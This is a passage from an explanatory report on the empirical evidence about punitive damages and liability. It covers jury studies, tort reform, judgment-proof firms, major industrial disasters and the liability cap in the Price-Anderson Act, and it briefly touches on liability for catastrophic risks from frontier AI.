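| Fraud and other financial harm | 47 | $318,000 | 1.0 |
| Assault | 43 | $60,000 | 0.4 |
| Products liability | 20 | $667,000 | 0.8 |
| Professional negligence | 12 | $1 million | 2.5 |
| All types, including others | 270 | $152,000 | 0.7 |

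The most recent national survey, by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, covers state-court trials in 2005. Plaintiffs received punitive damages in 5% of the trials they won. The median punitive award was $64,000, and 13% of the awards were for $1 million or more.

In *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform* (2004), Joni Hersch and Viscusi found 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million. Juries made 95% of them, and the amounts were not significantly correlated with compensatory damages. But many plaintiffs never collect the full sum. Of the twenty largest awards in Florida, six were against defendants who had no lawyer, and at least half led to a reduced payment or none. Viscusi found earlier that plaintiffs in products cases received only 29% of the punitive damages awarded at trial.

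### How predictable the awards are

In 1997, the law professor Theodore Eisenberg and his co-authors reported a strong correlation between punitive and compensatory damages in real verdicts. They concluded that critics had exaggerated how unpredictable punitive damages were. Polinsky reached a different conclusion in a published comment on the same data.

Part of the dispute is about how to measure errors in predicting awards. Eisenberg's group predicted the logarithm of the award, which measures errors as multiples. A model that usually comes within a factor of ten of the actual award is useful when awards run from $1,000 to $1 billion, but a firm with a predicted award of $10 million might pay $1 million or $100 million. Sunstein and colleagues accept Eisenberg's result, but reply that the size of the error in dollars matters to defendants because they pay in dollars.

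How well awards can be predicted also depends on what is known when the prediction is made. Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found that the type of lawsuit and the identity of the defendant explained only 1 or 2% of the variation in awards. Vidmar objects that variables this crude can't show that juries are erratic, because they leave out how badly the company behaved. But these variables are close to what a firm knows when it decides how much to spend on safety. No one has been hurt yet, so the firm can't use the compensation in a future case to predict the punitive damages.

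In *Exxon*, the U.S. Supreme Court used figures from a later study by Eisenberg's group. The median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 0.62 for juries and 0.66 for judges, but the means were 2.90 and 1.60, and the standard deviations were 13.81 and 4.54. The justices concluded that the typical award was reasonable and that the problem was how widely awards varied. They added that another Alabama jury had awarded no punitive damages in a case very similar to Dr Gore's complaint about his repainted BMW.

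Eisenberg told a reporter that the Court "went seriously astray" in using his work to justify a reduced award, according to the ABA Journal. A few tiny claims can dominate an average of ratios. For example, a Florida jury once awarded $1 in compensation and $14,000 in punitive damages. In a sample of 270 cases, that award alone would add about 52 to the mean ratio, although $14,000 is not a large sum for most firms.

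Replacing juries with judges might make less difference than these figures suggest. Eisenberg and his co-authors compared jury and judge trials in 45 large counties in 1996, allowing for differences in the types of case. They found no substantial difference in how often judges and juries awarded punitive damages or in the typical ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, although jury awards varied more. Hersch and Viscusi analysed data from the same survey but found that juries were more likely to award punitive damages and gave larger amounts. Both groups found the clearest difference among the biggest awards.

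### Why the experiments and the records differ

In the Phoenix jury study, the median punitive award in a typical case was $1 million, five times the compensatory damages. In Florida, the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 0.7. Much of this gap is probably due to differences in the cases. Several of the cases written for the experiment involved companies that had knowingly ignored a danger, and such companies often settle before trial.

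A simpler explanation for the difference in predictability is that the experiments and court records measure different things. Compensation is the best predictor of punitive damages in real cases, but the experimenters set it at $200,000 in every case, so it could not explain any of the variation in their results. Court records can't show what a second jury would have done with the same evidence, because a real case normally has only one jury. It can therefore be true both that real awards rise with compensation and that two juries hearing the same case would choose very different sums.

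### Pricing a small chance of catastrophe

Under Weil's proposal, a jury would set punitive damages according to the chance that a near miss would have become a catastrophe. None of these experiments gave jurors that task. But if awards don't change when the chance of paying falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100, there is little reason to expect them to fall by 90% when the chance of a catastrophe falls from 0.2% to 0.02%.

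Jurors' sense of justice may also work against the proposal. Sunstein and colleagues found that people wanted harsher punishment when the victim's injury was worse, even if the company's conduct was the same. A near miss causes little injury, so jurors may punish the developer lightly for risking millions of deaths.

Court records show that juries usually keep punitive damages in proportion to compensation. This makes ordinary awards more predictable, but it ties them to the harm that occurred. In the clinical-trial example, punitive damages are meant to charge for a catastrophe that was risked but did not happen. A jury that followed the typical Florida ratio would add about $7 million to the patients' $10 million of compensation. That $7 million would cover 0.35% of the $2 billion in expected harm from the catastrophe.

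A lawyer could try to break that link by asking for $2 billion. Sunstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which jurors awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more. The award might then be the right size, but only if the lawyer asked for the right amount, and the jury would probably be just as open to a request for $20 billion.

The experiments suggest dividing the work between jurors and a judge or specialist agency. Jurors are good at ranking conduct by how blameworthy it is, so they could decide whether a developer deserves to pay punitive damages, and the judge or agency could calculate the amount from a published formula. Sunstein and colleagues proposed something similar for punitive damages in general. Vidmar's evidence that juries seldom award extravagant sums is a fair reply in ordinary cases. It is much less reassuring about catastrophic risk, for which a modest multiple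 of the victims' losses would be far too low.

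## Laboratory and field studies: whether firms take less care when they will not pay in full

An award of the right size improves safety only if firms respond to the prospect of paying it. To test whether they do, researchers look for a difference in liability that affects only some firms, then compare the number of accidents or amount of pollution in the two groups. The results are fairly consistent for firms that can escape their debts through bankruptcy, but much harder to interpret for punitive damages.

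### States without punitive damages

Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington did not generally allow punitive damages in the early 1990s. In a 1998 article on the social costs of punitive damages, which Exxon partly funded, Viscusi compared these four states with the other 46 and Washington, D.C. If the threat of punitive damages makes firms careful, the four states should have been more dangerous.

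| Measure | Four states without punitive damages | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–1992 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Share of plants reporting that they had reduced toxic releases | 36% | 36% |
| Accidental deaths per 100,000 people | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| Deaths from complications and errors in medical care per 100,000 people | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Product liability insurance premiums per person | $7.63 | $8.26 |

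None of these differences was statistically significant, and the four states looked slightly safer, if anything. Regressions that controlled for factors such as income and industry gave much the same result. Viscusi concluded that states should abolish punitive damages for corporate accidents and pollution, because the damages were costly and had no measurable benefit.

The comparison could easily have missed a real effect, however. Chemical accidents were a third more common in the states with punitive damages, and even that difference was not statistically significant. The deterrent effect of punitive damages is probably much smaller than a third. Plaintiffs receive them in about 5% of the trials they win, and the median award in Florida was 0.7 times compensation. Awards of that size and frequency would add only about 3.5% to what defendants pay, although a few very large awards raise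 the average. Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* calls this the best available study of punitive damages, but cautions that the lack of evidence may only reflect the limits of the data.

The two groups of states may also have been less distinct than they look. Viscusi counted Louisiana and Massachusetts as states with punitive damages and New Hampshire and Washington as states without them, although all four had similar rules in the Supreme Court's 2008 survey.

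In *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, the law professor David Luban (1998) listed thirteen errors in Viscusi's argument. His main objection to the data was that a national company may use the same safety practices everywhere, so that people in Michigan are safer because juries in Texas can punish the company. He also defended punitive damages as retribution, which would justify them even if they deterred nobody.

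Viscusi (1998), in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages*, replied that he had left out nationally marketed products such as cars and had chosen mostly local risks, such as chemical spills. He added that firms do respond to local incentives, and that differences between states in workers' compensation, for example, had reduced deaths at work by as much as a third. This is a good answer to Luban, but workers' compensation makes employers pay for injuries routinely, whereas punitive damages are rare. Firms might respond to both, with the effect visible only for workers' compensation. Viscusi accepted that no statistical test can prove an effect is zero.

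Theodore Eisenberg, whose research group had found that punitive damages were predictable, also criticised the article. Viscusi said that neither critic offered direct evidence that punitive damages deter. He argued that random awards cannot deter, and pointed out that Eisenberg's model explained only 12% of the variation in whether a winning plaintiff received punitive damages. He added that a firm could not use the model to predict which of its safety decisions was likely to lead to them.

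That last step doesn't follow, because even random awards give firms a reason to avoid accidents, provided that the firms have some idea of the average. Suppose a lottery decided which accidents led to punitive damages, and one accident in 20 cost the firm an extra $100 million. A firm that cut its annual chance of an accident from 2% to 1% would save an average of $50,000 a year in punitive damages, because it would have half as many accidents. But random awards don't make recklessness more expensive than an honest mistake that is equally dangerous.

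### Tort reform and accidental deaths

States have changed their liability laws many times since the 1980s, so researchers can compare each state with its own past as well as with other states. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, made both comparisons for eight kinds of reform between 1981 and 2000. They measured accidental deaths other than road deaths, and controlled for income, unemployment, age, alcohol consumption and the supply of hospital beds.

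The table gives their estimates for four of the reforms. The last column comes from a version of the model that lets each state's death rate follow its own trend, in case deaths were already falling faster in the states that passed reforms.

| Reform | Change in accidental deaths, main model | Change with state trends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on punitive damages | –0.5% (not significant) | –0.4% (not significant) |
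| Stronger evidence required for punitive damages | –2.6% | +0.9% (not significant) |
| Limits on manufacturers' liability for products | –3.8% | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Damages reduced by what the victim's insurance has paid | +4.7% | +3.6% |

Rubin and Shepherd estimated that the reforms together were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths over the period. They suggest that lower liability makes medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find, and that this can outweigh any loss of care. That is plausible for a drug company but has little relevance to a firm whose product endangers strangers without protecting anyone.

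The estimates for punitive damages are fragile. The apparent benefit of requiring stronger evidence disappears once the model allows each state its own trend. When Rubin and Shepherd used another method, meant to account for states choosing their own reforms, caps on punitive damages seemed to cut accidental deaths by 23%, which is hard to believe. An earlier draft of *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* listed these caps among its main findings. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) found fewer road deaths in states with punitive caps but more in those requiring stronger evidence. Overall, it associated tort reform with about 7,500 additional deaths.

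In the main model of the 2007 study, the result for punitive caps is consistent with anything from 2.7% fewer deaths to 1.7% more. Even this narrow range allows for a large effect on the deaths that liability could affect, because many of the deaths counted were falls, poisonings and drownings for which no company was responsible. If liability could affect only a tenth of the deaths, a 17% increase in that tenth would raise the total by 1.7%.

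Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, dealt with part of this problem by leaving out drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. They also checked the text of each statute, because errors in earlier lists of reforms may explain some of the conflicting results. When they allowed each state its own trend, they again found that changes to punitive damages had no effect on deaths.

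Carvell and colleagues' main finding is that deaths fell by 2.8% after states limited joint and several liability, a rule that lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. Most states have limited it, usually by protecting defendants who bear only a small part of the blame. Deaths fell even though the richest defendants could now expect to pay less. Carvell and colleagues suggest that a rich defendant now gains by showing that others were also to blame. Those others may then have to defend themselves in court, which gives even people with no money a reason to be careful. The effect was similar for deaths outside hospitals, so better medical treatment probably does not explain it.

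The reform in the last row of the table is the closest of these to a direct test of the accident model. Courts traditionally ignored the victim's own insurance when setting damages. If a state instead deducts the insurance payment, the injurer pays less than the harm. Rubin and Shepherd found that deaths rose after reforms of this kind, and the result held when they controlled for state trends. Carvell and colleagues also found an increase in deaths, concentrated among the elderly, who are especially likely to have insurance that a court could deduct.

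### Why caps are a poor test

A cap on punitive damages can change a firm's behaviour only if it changes what the firm expects to pay. *The Effects of Tort Reform*, a Congressional Budget Office report, counted 34 states that had enacted caps. Some limited punitive damages to two or three times compensation, while others set fixed amounts from $250,000 to $10 million. A limit of three times compensation does not affect an ordinary award of 0.7 times compensation, so it is unsurprising that studies that treat all these caps as one reform find little effect.

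Researchers disagree even about whether the caps have lowered awards. Eisenberg's later review, *The Empirical Effects of Tort Reform*, found little evidence that the reforms had changed the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (McMichael and Viscusi, 2017) found that caps reduced the size of punitive awards but not their frequency. If Eisenberg is right, the reforms barely changed expected liability, and studies of caps cannot show whether a larger change would affect safety.

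One graduate essay, *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?* (Marchand, 2016), did find the effect that deterrence theory predicts. It compared firms' releases of hazardous chemicals across states and years. Releases rose after states capped punitive damages and fell after they limited joint and several liability. Pollution is a better measure of firms' care than accidental deaths because companies cause most of the pollution recorded in the data. But the finding conflicts with Viscusi's earlier comparison and needs confirmation from other researchers.

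### Firms that can leave the bill unpaid

Stronger evidence comes from changes in the law on whether anyone has to pay for a bankrupt firm's harm. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. Some regional appeals courts had held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or could have. After the ruling, a parent was liable as an operator only if it had helped run the polluting plant.

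Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the regions where parents gained this protection with plants in regions where they already had it. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, and they could compare plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic pollution into the ground. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to equipment and production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production.

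The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances. The judgment-proof model predicts this, because a subsidiary that can pay for its own clean-up gains nothing from its parent's protection. Share prices of the parents most exposed to the case rose by about 1% around the time of the oral arguments, which suggests that investors valued the protection. However, the study measures pounds of chemicals, and a pound of one chemical may do far more harm than a pound of another.

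In 2009, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin ruled in the opposite direction, deciding in *United States v. Apex Oil* that bankruptcy did not free a company from an order to clean up its pollution. In *Bankruptcy Claim Dischargeability and Public Externalities*, the law professor Michael Ohlrogge compared plants affected by the ruling with plants elsewhere and found that the affected firms put more effort into managing their toxic chemicals. The study is weaker evidence by itself, because the ruling covered only three states and came during a deep recession, but it fits well with Akey and Appel's result.

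A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy cover, typically a bond, for damage that their own assets could not pay for. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based the price on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The law should therefore have affected small firms most, since they had been able to rely on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage.

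Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large drillers responded. Small firms improved their environmental records substantially and produced less. Larger firms with better records took over most of the production the small firms gave up. Some expensive drilling stopped, and it may have been costing society more than it was worth. Both care and the amount of activity therefore changed in the direction Shavell's theory predicts. The main weakness is that small and large drillers differ in many other ways, so a change in oil prices or technology could also have affected them differently.

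Some drillers still leave the public with the bill despite the rule. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes how the city of Midland traced salt in its groundwater to Heritage Standard, a small driller, and complained to the state in 2007. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2010. The clean-up was still unfinished in January 2026, and the state also has to plug six wells that the company abandoned. Texas has more than 11,000 such wells left to plug. That total may include wells abandoned before the 2001 law took effect, so it does not show that the law failed.

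*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the 2025 paper on frontier AI, suggests that insurers would make firms at risk of insolvency take a minimum level of care, but not as much care as would be best for society.

Stricter liability can also change which firms do dangerous work. According to Marchand, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that the growth of workers' right to sue over hazardous chemicals had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20%, as larger companies moved risky work into firms with few assets to lose. Other changes in liability law at the same time may explain part of the increase.

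*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) found less evidence of this. It compared states with different laws on strict liability for toxic waste. It found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of toxic releases, but only after accounting for the possibility that the states with the worst pollution are the most likely to adopt it. Small firms did seem to specialise in riskier processes, though their number had not necessarily grown.

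### Liability in the laboratory

An experiment can change the liability rule and keep everything else the same, which doesn't happen when a state legislature changes it. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (2014), Vera Angelova and her co-authors had participants play firms that could pay to reduce the chance of an accident that would hurt someone else. Participants faced no liability, strict liability or negligence. The experimenters also varied whether the firm could pay for all the harm.

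Participants invested more in safety under either liability rule than under none, and the two rules worked about equally well. Whether the firm could pay in full made no difference. The experimenters' model had predicted this for their version of the game, so the result is not evidence against the judgment-proof problem. Unexpectedly, many participants invested in safety even when they faced no liability, so liability had a much smaller effect than predicted.

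People may be reluctant to hurt others even when they would pay nothing for the harm. It is unclear how far this applies to a company, where the person who decides on a precaution may never meet the victims and may have a manager asking about costs. The sums at stake in laboratory experiments are also small.

### What firms choose to invent

Liability also affects which products firms develop. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied the case of Vitek, a judgment-proof maker of jaw implants that went bankrupt around 1990 after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of polymer for each implant. Other suppliers, fearing similar lawsuits, became reluctant to sell materials to makers of permanent implants.

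In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by about 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. A supplier could protect itself by leaving a small market, but the implant makers could not easily replace the polymers. Because the study counts patents, it cannot show whether the lost inventions would have helped patients more than they harmed them.

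Liability can also encourage invention. In an earlier article, *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited the damages that doctors and hospitals could owe. Doctors who expect to pay for mistakes probably have more reason to buy equipment that prevents them. The two findings are compatible because liability increased demand for devices that reduced the buyer's risk, but cut off the supply of a material whose seller earned almost nothing from it and could owe large damages.

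This finding supports Gabriel Weil's claim that liability can lead firms to look for new safety measures, though the inventors studied sold to the people who faced liability. It also gives some support to his critics, who fear that strict liability would discourage useful products.

### From spills to catastrophes

Researchers have tested some parts of the theory much more thoroughly than others. Several studies support the prediction that firms take less care when bankruptcy or a corporate structure protects them from paying, and evidence from the Texas law suggests that compulsory cover can reverse this. The studies of insurance deductions support the more basic prediction that injurers are less careful when damages fall below the harm. The evidence on punitive damages is too weak to show whether they make firms safer.

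Nobody has tested the damage multiplier on real firms, because courts do not set damages according to each firm's chance of escaping liability. There is also no evidence on how a firm would respond to punitive damages for a catastrophe that nearly happened. Weil's proposal works only if precautions against small harms also prevent large ones, and none of these studies examined whether they do.

The harms in these studies were also frequent and moderate enough for firms and insurers to learn from them. Akey and Appel cite an average cost of $43 million to clean up a site on the federal list of the most polluted places. An insurer that covers hundreds of drillers soon learns which ones are careless, but it cannot learn this way about a disaster that has never happened. Managers might also misjudge a very small risk. When Viscusi surveyed almost a hundred judges, they overestimated small risks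 and underestimated large ones, as most people do. A manager who overestimates a small risk would be more careful than the model predicts, while one who dismisses it entirely would be less careful.

Future data may not settle the matter. If ten firms each had a 0.2% chance a year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a new liability law that halved the risk would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year. But the chance of no disaster in 20 years would be about 67% without the law and 82% with it, so the most likely record would be the same in both cases. Researchers would have to judge the law by the firms' safety spending and smaller accidents, and then decide how much they could infer from either about the risk of a disaster.

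## Disasters: how much of the harm firms paid for

Most of the polluters in the field studies caused harm that a mid-sized company could pay for. A few industrial disasters have each caused billions of dollars of harm, and the payments that followed show how much of such a loss the firm bears. The table covers five of these disasters, with amounts not adjusted for inflation.

| Disaster | Estimated harm | What the firm paid | Punitive part | Who bore the rest | What became of the firm |
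|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | No agreed total; India claimed about $3.3 billion | $470 million in 1989 | None | Victims and the Indian state | Survived; Dow Chemical bought it in 2001 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Alaska, 1989 | About $5.4 billion, including the clean-up | About $3.9 billion, plus interest, over 20 years | $507.5 million | Fishing towns and the wider public | Remained highly profitable |
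| *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, Gulf of Mexico, 2010 | No agreed total; $17 billion for damage to nature alone | About $65 billion before tax, with instalments into the early 2030s | No punitive damages; $5.5 billion civil penalty | Taxpayers and BP's partners | Survived by selling assets |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan, 2011 | ¥23 trillion (official) to ¥80 trillion (private) | More than ¥10 trillion so far, mostly with money advanced by the state | None | The state, other utilities and electricity customers | The state took control in 2012 |
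| PG&E wildfires, California, 2015–2018 | More than $30 billion, by the company's estimate | $25.5 billion, partly in shares, mostly from 2020 | No punitive damages; criminal fine of about $3.5 million | Victims and insurers | Bankrupt from 2019 to 2020 |

The amounts firms paid are known much more precisely than the harm they caused. More than half of the *Exxon Valdez* harm estimate comes from a survey that asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill, and the estimate of BP's damage to nature uses the same method. Economists dispute the reliability of such surveys because respondents don't have to pay the amounts they name. Even the number of deaths at Bhopal is in doubt. The Indian authorities have recognised about 5,000, while other estimates exceed 15,000.

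### Firms that could have paid more

The Supreme Court cut Exxon's punitive damages to $507.5 million, a tenth of the jury's award, but the company still did not pay the whole sum at once. Exxon paid $383 million in September 2008, according to Faegre Drinker's *Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Litigation Update* (2010). It held back $70 million, which it said the plaintiffs owed it for the costs of its appeal. Its reasoning, according to Legal Planet's *The End of the Exxon Valdez Legal Saga* (2009), was that the appeal had been largely successful.

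The plaintiffs also wanted interest on the award from the original judgment in 1996. That interest came to about $488 million, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Partial Settlement Reached on Exxon Valdez Punitive Damages* (2008). Exxon said it owed no interest for the period before June 2008. An appeals court sided with the plaintiffs and ordered 5.9% a year from September 1996, according to Claims Journal (2009). Exxon therefore owed nearly $1 billion in all, 20 years after the spill. Without the interest for those years, the delay would have roughly halved the value of the award, since $507.5 million paid in 2008 was worth only about $259 million in 1996 at that rate.

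Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Rules $2.5 Billion Exxon-Valdez Damages Excessive* (2008) reports that Exxon Mobil had recently earned $40.6 billion in a year. The punitive damages the Court allowed, before interest, were less than five days of that profit. For deterrence, though, the damages should be compared with the harm. Exxon's chairman put its other costs from the spill at roughly $3.4 billion, according to Scientific American's *Prince William Sound and Fury*. If the harm was $5.4 billion, Exxon would have paid 63% of it without punitive damages and 72% with them. The jury's $5 billion award would have raised Exxon's bill to more than one and a half times the harm. The $2.5 billion award that the Supreme Court struck down would have brought the bill closest to the harm. This calculation depends heavily on the household survey, and a lower value for the damage to nature would favour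 a smaller award.

Union Carbide paid a much smaller share. Its Indian subsidiary ran the pesticide plant at Bhopal, where a leak of toxic gas injured more than half a million people. India sued in New York, but an American judge sent the case to India's courts in 1986. In 1989 the government settled every claim for $470 million, which was 14% of what it had asked for and roughly $800 for each person who eventually received compensation, before interest. Union Carbide had annual sales of about $9 billion, and its share price rose on the news of the settlement. The settlement was low because the victims had to sue in a country where awards were low and their government negotiated for them, not because the company lacked the assets to pay more. India later asked for about $1 billion more, but its Supreme Court refused in 2023 to reopen the settlement.

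BP came closest to paying in full for the harm from a disaster. The *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers, and the well below it leaked for 87 days. US law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages other than clean-up costs at $75 million, unless the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP waived the cap under intense political pressure, and by early 2018 it put its costs at about $65 billion.

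None of that was punitive damages. The trial judge found BP reckless, but under the regional appeals court's precedents he could not award punitive damages against a company for recklessness that its management had not approved. The Supreme Court had divided equally in *Exxon* on whether to allow such awards. The nearest equivalent was a $5.5 billion civil penalty under the Clean Water Act, which BP is paying over 15 years.

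In mid-2016, BP estimated that the Deepwater Horizon spill had cost it $61.6 billion before tax and $44 billion after tax. Tax relief therefore shifted nearly 29% of the cost to the public. But because companies can also deduct most of their spending on safety, this weakened BP's incentive to prevent accidents less than it would have if safety spending were not deductible.

### Firms that could not pay

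Japanese law made Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco), which ran the Fukushima plant, liable for all the damage from the accident, even if it had not been careless. But the law required only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar cover for each site, about 0.5% of the official estimate of the accident's cost. Tepco's equity before the accident was roughly ¥3 trillion.

The state therefore advanced the compensation money through a new public body, and in 2012 it put ¥1 trillion into Tepco in return for a majority of the votes. Tepco and the other nuclear utilities are repaying the advances over decades, largely out of customers' electricity bills. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former Tepco executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, far more than they had, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2025.

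A firm that expects such a rescue has less to fear from a disaster, a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls "charity hazard". Tepco's shareholders, however, lost about 90% of the value of their shares. The rescue mainly protected the victims, the lenders and the electricity supply.

California makes a utility pay for property that its equipment burns, even if the utility was not negligent. In 2018 a power line owned by PG&E, which supplies much of northern California, started the Camp Fire. The fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later, citing more than $30 billion in possible wildfire liabilities.

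PG&E's settlements came to $25.5 billion. Insurers, which had already paid their own customers, accepted $11 billion for claims of about $20 billion. Local governments received $1 billion. The remaining $13.5 billion went to a trust for the victims, but half of it was in PG&E shares, so the victims' compensation depended partly on the company's share price. By 2024, the trust had paid each victim roughly 70% of what it judged they were owed. PG&E's earlier shareholders kept a smaller and much less valuable stake in the company.

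California has since set up a wildfire fund of up to $21 billion. The utilities' shareholders and customers each finance half of it. The fund makes another bankruptcy less likely and spreads the cost of one utility's fires across the others.

### Payment afterwards and care beforehand

A firm's precautions depend on what it expects to pay if an accident happens, which may be very different from what it ends up paying. BP paid $65 billion, more than 800 times the $75 million liability cap in force when it drilled the well. That total does not show what its managers expected. They may have ignored the cap because they knew it would not protect a reckless company, or they may never have considered a spill of that size.

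The list of disasters also leaves out every firm that was careful enough to avoid one. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a disaster, and the threat of liability halves that chance. On average there will be five disasters instead of ten. In those five, the firms will look as careless and the victims as badly compensated as they would have in the other five, so even close study would not show that liability had prevented half the disasters.

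Comparing a firm before and after a disaster does not isolate the effect of its liability payments, because the law usually changes at the same time. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress required new oil tankers to have double hulls, so any later fall in spills cannot be due to Exxon's payments alone.

PG&E is a partial exception, since a large penalty failed to prevent a later disaster. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. State regulators imposed a $1.6 billion penalty in 2015, and a federal jury convicted the company of safety crimes the next year. PG&E was on probation when the Camp Fire began. Better pipeline inspections do little to keep power lines from starting fires, a difficulty that Weil's elasticities are meant to address. Even so, nobody knows how many more fires there would have been without the penalty.

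### The Price-Anderson Act

Before any nuclear disaster had happened, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of companies that run nuclear reactors and ensures that money is available up to the cap. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for an accident at a large reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
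| Insurance for the site | An insurance pool | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The law limits the owners' payments to $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so the second layer would take more than six years to fill. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, points out that the delay makes the money worth less than its face value. At an interest rate of 5%, the $15 billion would be worth between $12 billion and $13 billion at the time of the accident.

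In exchange for the cap, the operator has to give up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence. In terms of the damage formula, the Act raises the operator's chance of paying to nearly 100% but limits the amount.

Nuclear insurance has also paid small claims quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurers gave living expenses to families who left their homes during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Some families returned what they had not spent. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer of coverage, though the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. No American nuclear accident has reached the second layer.

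The cost of an accident like Fukushima would far exceed the American pool for a single accident. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the Japanese public have exceeded $90 billion. It calculates that the American limit would be $47.8 billion if three reactors at one site released radiation, since each would trigger its own round of payments. Earth Track, using the official Japanese estimate of the time, put the cost of Fukushima at more than 15 times the single-accident pool. The yen has since fallen and the pool has grown, so the multiple is closer to ten at ¥150 to the dollar.

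Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts carry much less cover. They do not contribute to the second layer and need at most $74 million of insurance. The federal government pays for harm above that, up to a total of $560 million.

### The bar on punitive damages

Since 1988 the Price-Anderson Act has forbidden punitive damages against anyone whose liability the government has agreed to pay. The Department of Energy (2021) explains in a legislative history that Congress did not want taxpayers to fund a punishment. The ban clearly covers the contractors that run the department's nuclear sites, because the government pays all their liability up to $16.6 billion.

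How far the bar on punitive damages applies to ordinary power plants is less clear. One Senate committee said it did not protect plant owners whom the department had not agreed to cover. Another said it would protect them if punitive damages pushed the total beyond the two private layers. On either reading, a court could still award punitive damages for a small accident that the private layers could pay for. Weil's near-miss damages would be useful for these accidents, although the usual limits on the punitive ratio would apply. A court let the Three Mile Island plaintiffs seek punitive damages because the accident came before the 1988 law (Environmental Law Reporter 1995), but they lost their main injury claims.

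A large release of radiation would be easy to trace to its plant, so the loss of punitive damages matters less than the cap on liability. The cap would leave most of the harm from the worst accidents uncompensated.

### How large the subsidy is

An operator that does not have to insure harm above the liability cap receives a subsidy even in years without an accident. The subsidy equals the expected harm above the cap plus what an insurer would charge for overheads and profit.

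Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, made the first formal estimate of the subsidy that nuclear operators receive from the cap on their liability. They took the premiums that operators paid for their first $160 million of cover and a government estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then fitted a curve to estimate the likelihood of accidents between those two levels. They put the subsidy at $60 million a year for each reactor under the old limit of $560 million, and about $21 million after Congress raised the limit to $7 billion in 1988.

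In *Capping Environmental Liability*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had wrongly assumed that the insurance covered only accidents that did less than $160 million of harm. It paid for the first $160 million of harm from any accident, so the same premium implied a lower risk. The corrected subsidies were $13.3 million and $2.3 million. When Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied the method to a Canadian reactor, the estimated subsidy ranged from C$0.7 million to C$208 million a year, depending on which expert's worst case they used.

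The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* put the subsidy at about $600,000 a year, when the liability limit was about $10 billion. It relied on engineers' estimates of how often accidents would happen and concluded that the subsidy was less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. The published figures do not fully explain this result. In the example given, an accident that does $500 billion of harm happens three times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year. Less severe accidents may account for the rest.

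These estimates disagree mainly because nobody knows the chance of a disaster. An accident that did $100 billion of harm would exceed today's cap by about $84 billion. If its annual chance were one in a million, the uncovered harm would average $84,000 a year, but at one in 10,000 it would average $8.4 million. Insurance premiums are weak evidence of the true chance. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year for its $500 million of cover, which would be a fair price if the annual chance of a claim for the full amount were 0.3%. That is far above engineers' estimates for a severe accident, but the premium also pays for small claims and overheads and compensates insurers for uncertainty.

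Heyes wrote in Regulation (2002) that his estimate and the one he had corrected were unreliable at best. Both depend on the assumption that someone at an insurance company knows the true risk, but he thinks insurers and economists are equally ignorant of it.

The nuclear industry says that nobody would build reactors in the United States without the cap. That could be true even though the subsidy is less than 1% of the cost. Investors may refuse to risk an entire company even when the average loss is tiny, and insurers may be unwilling to sell them enough cover.

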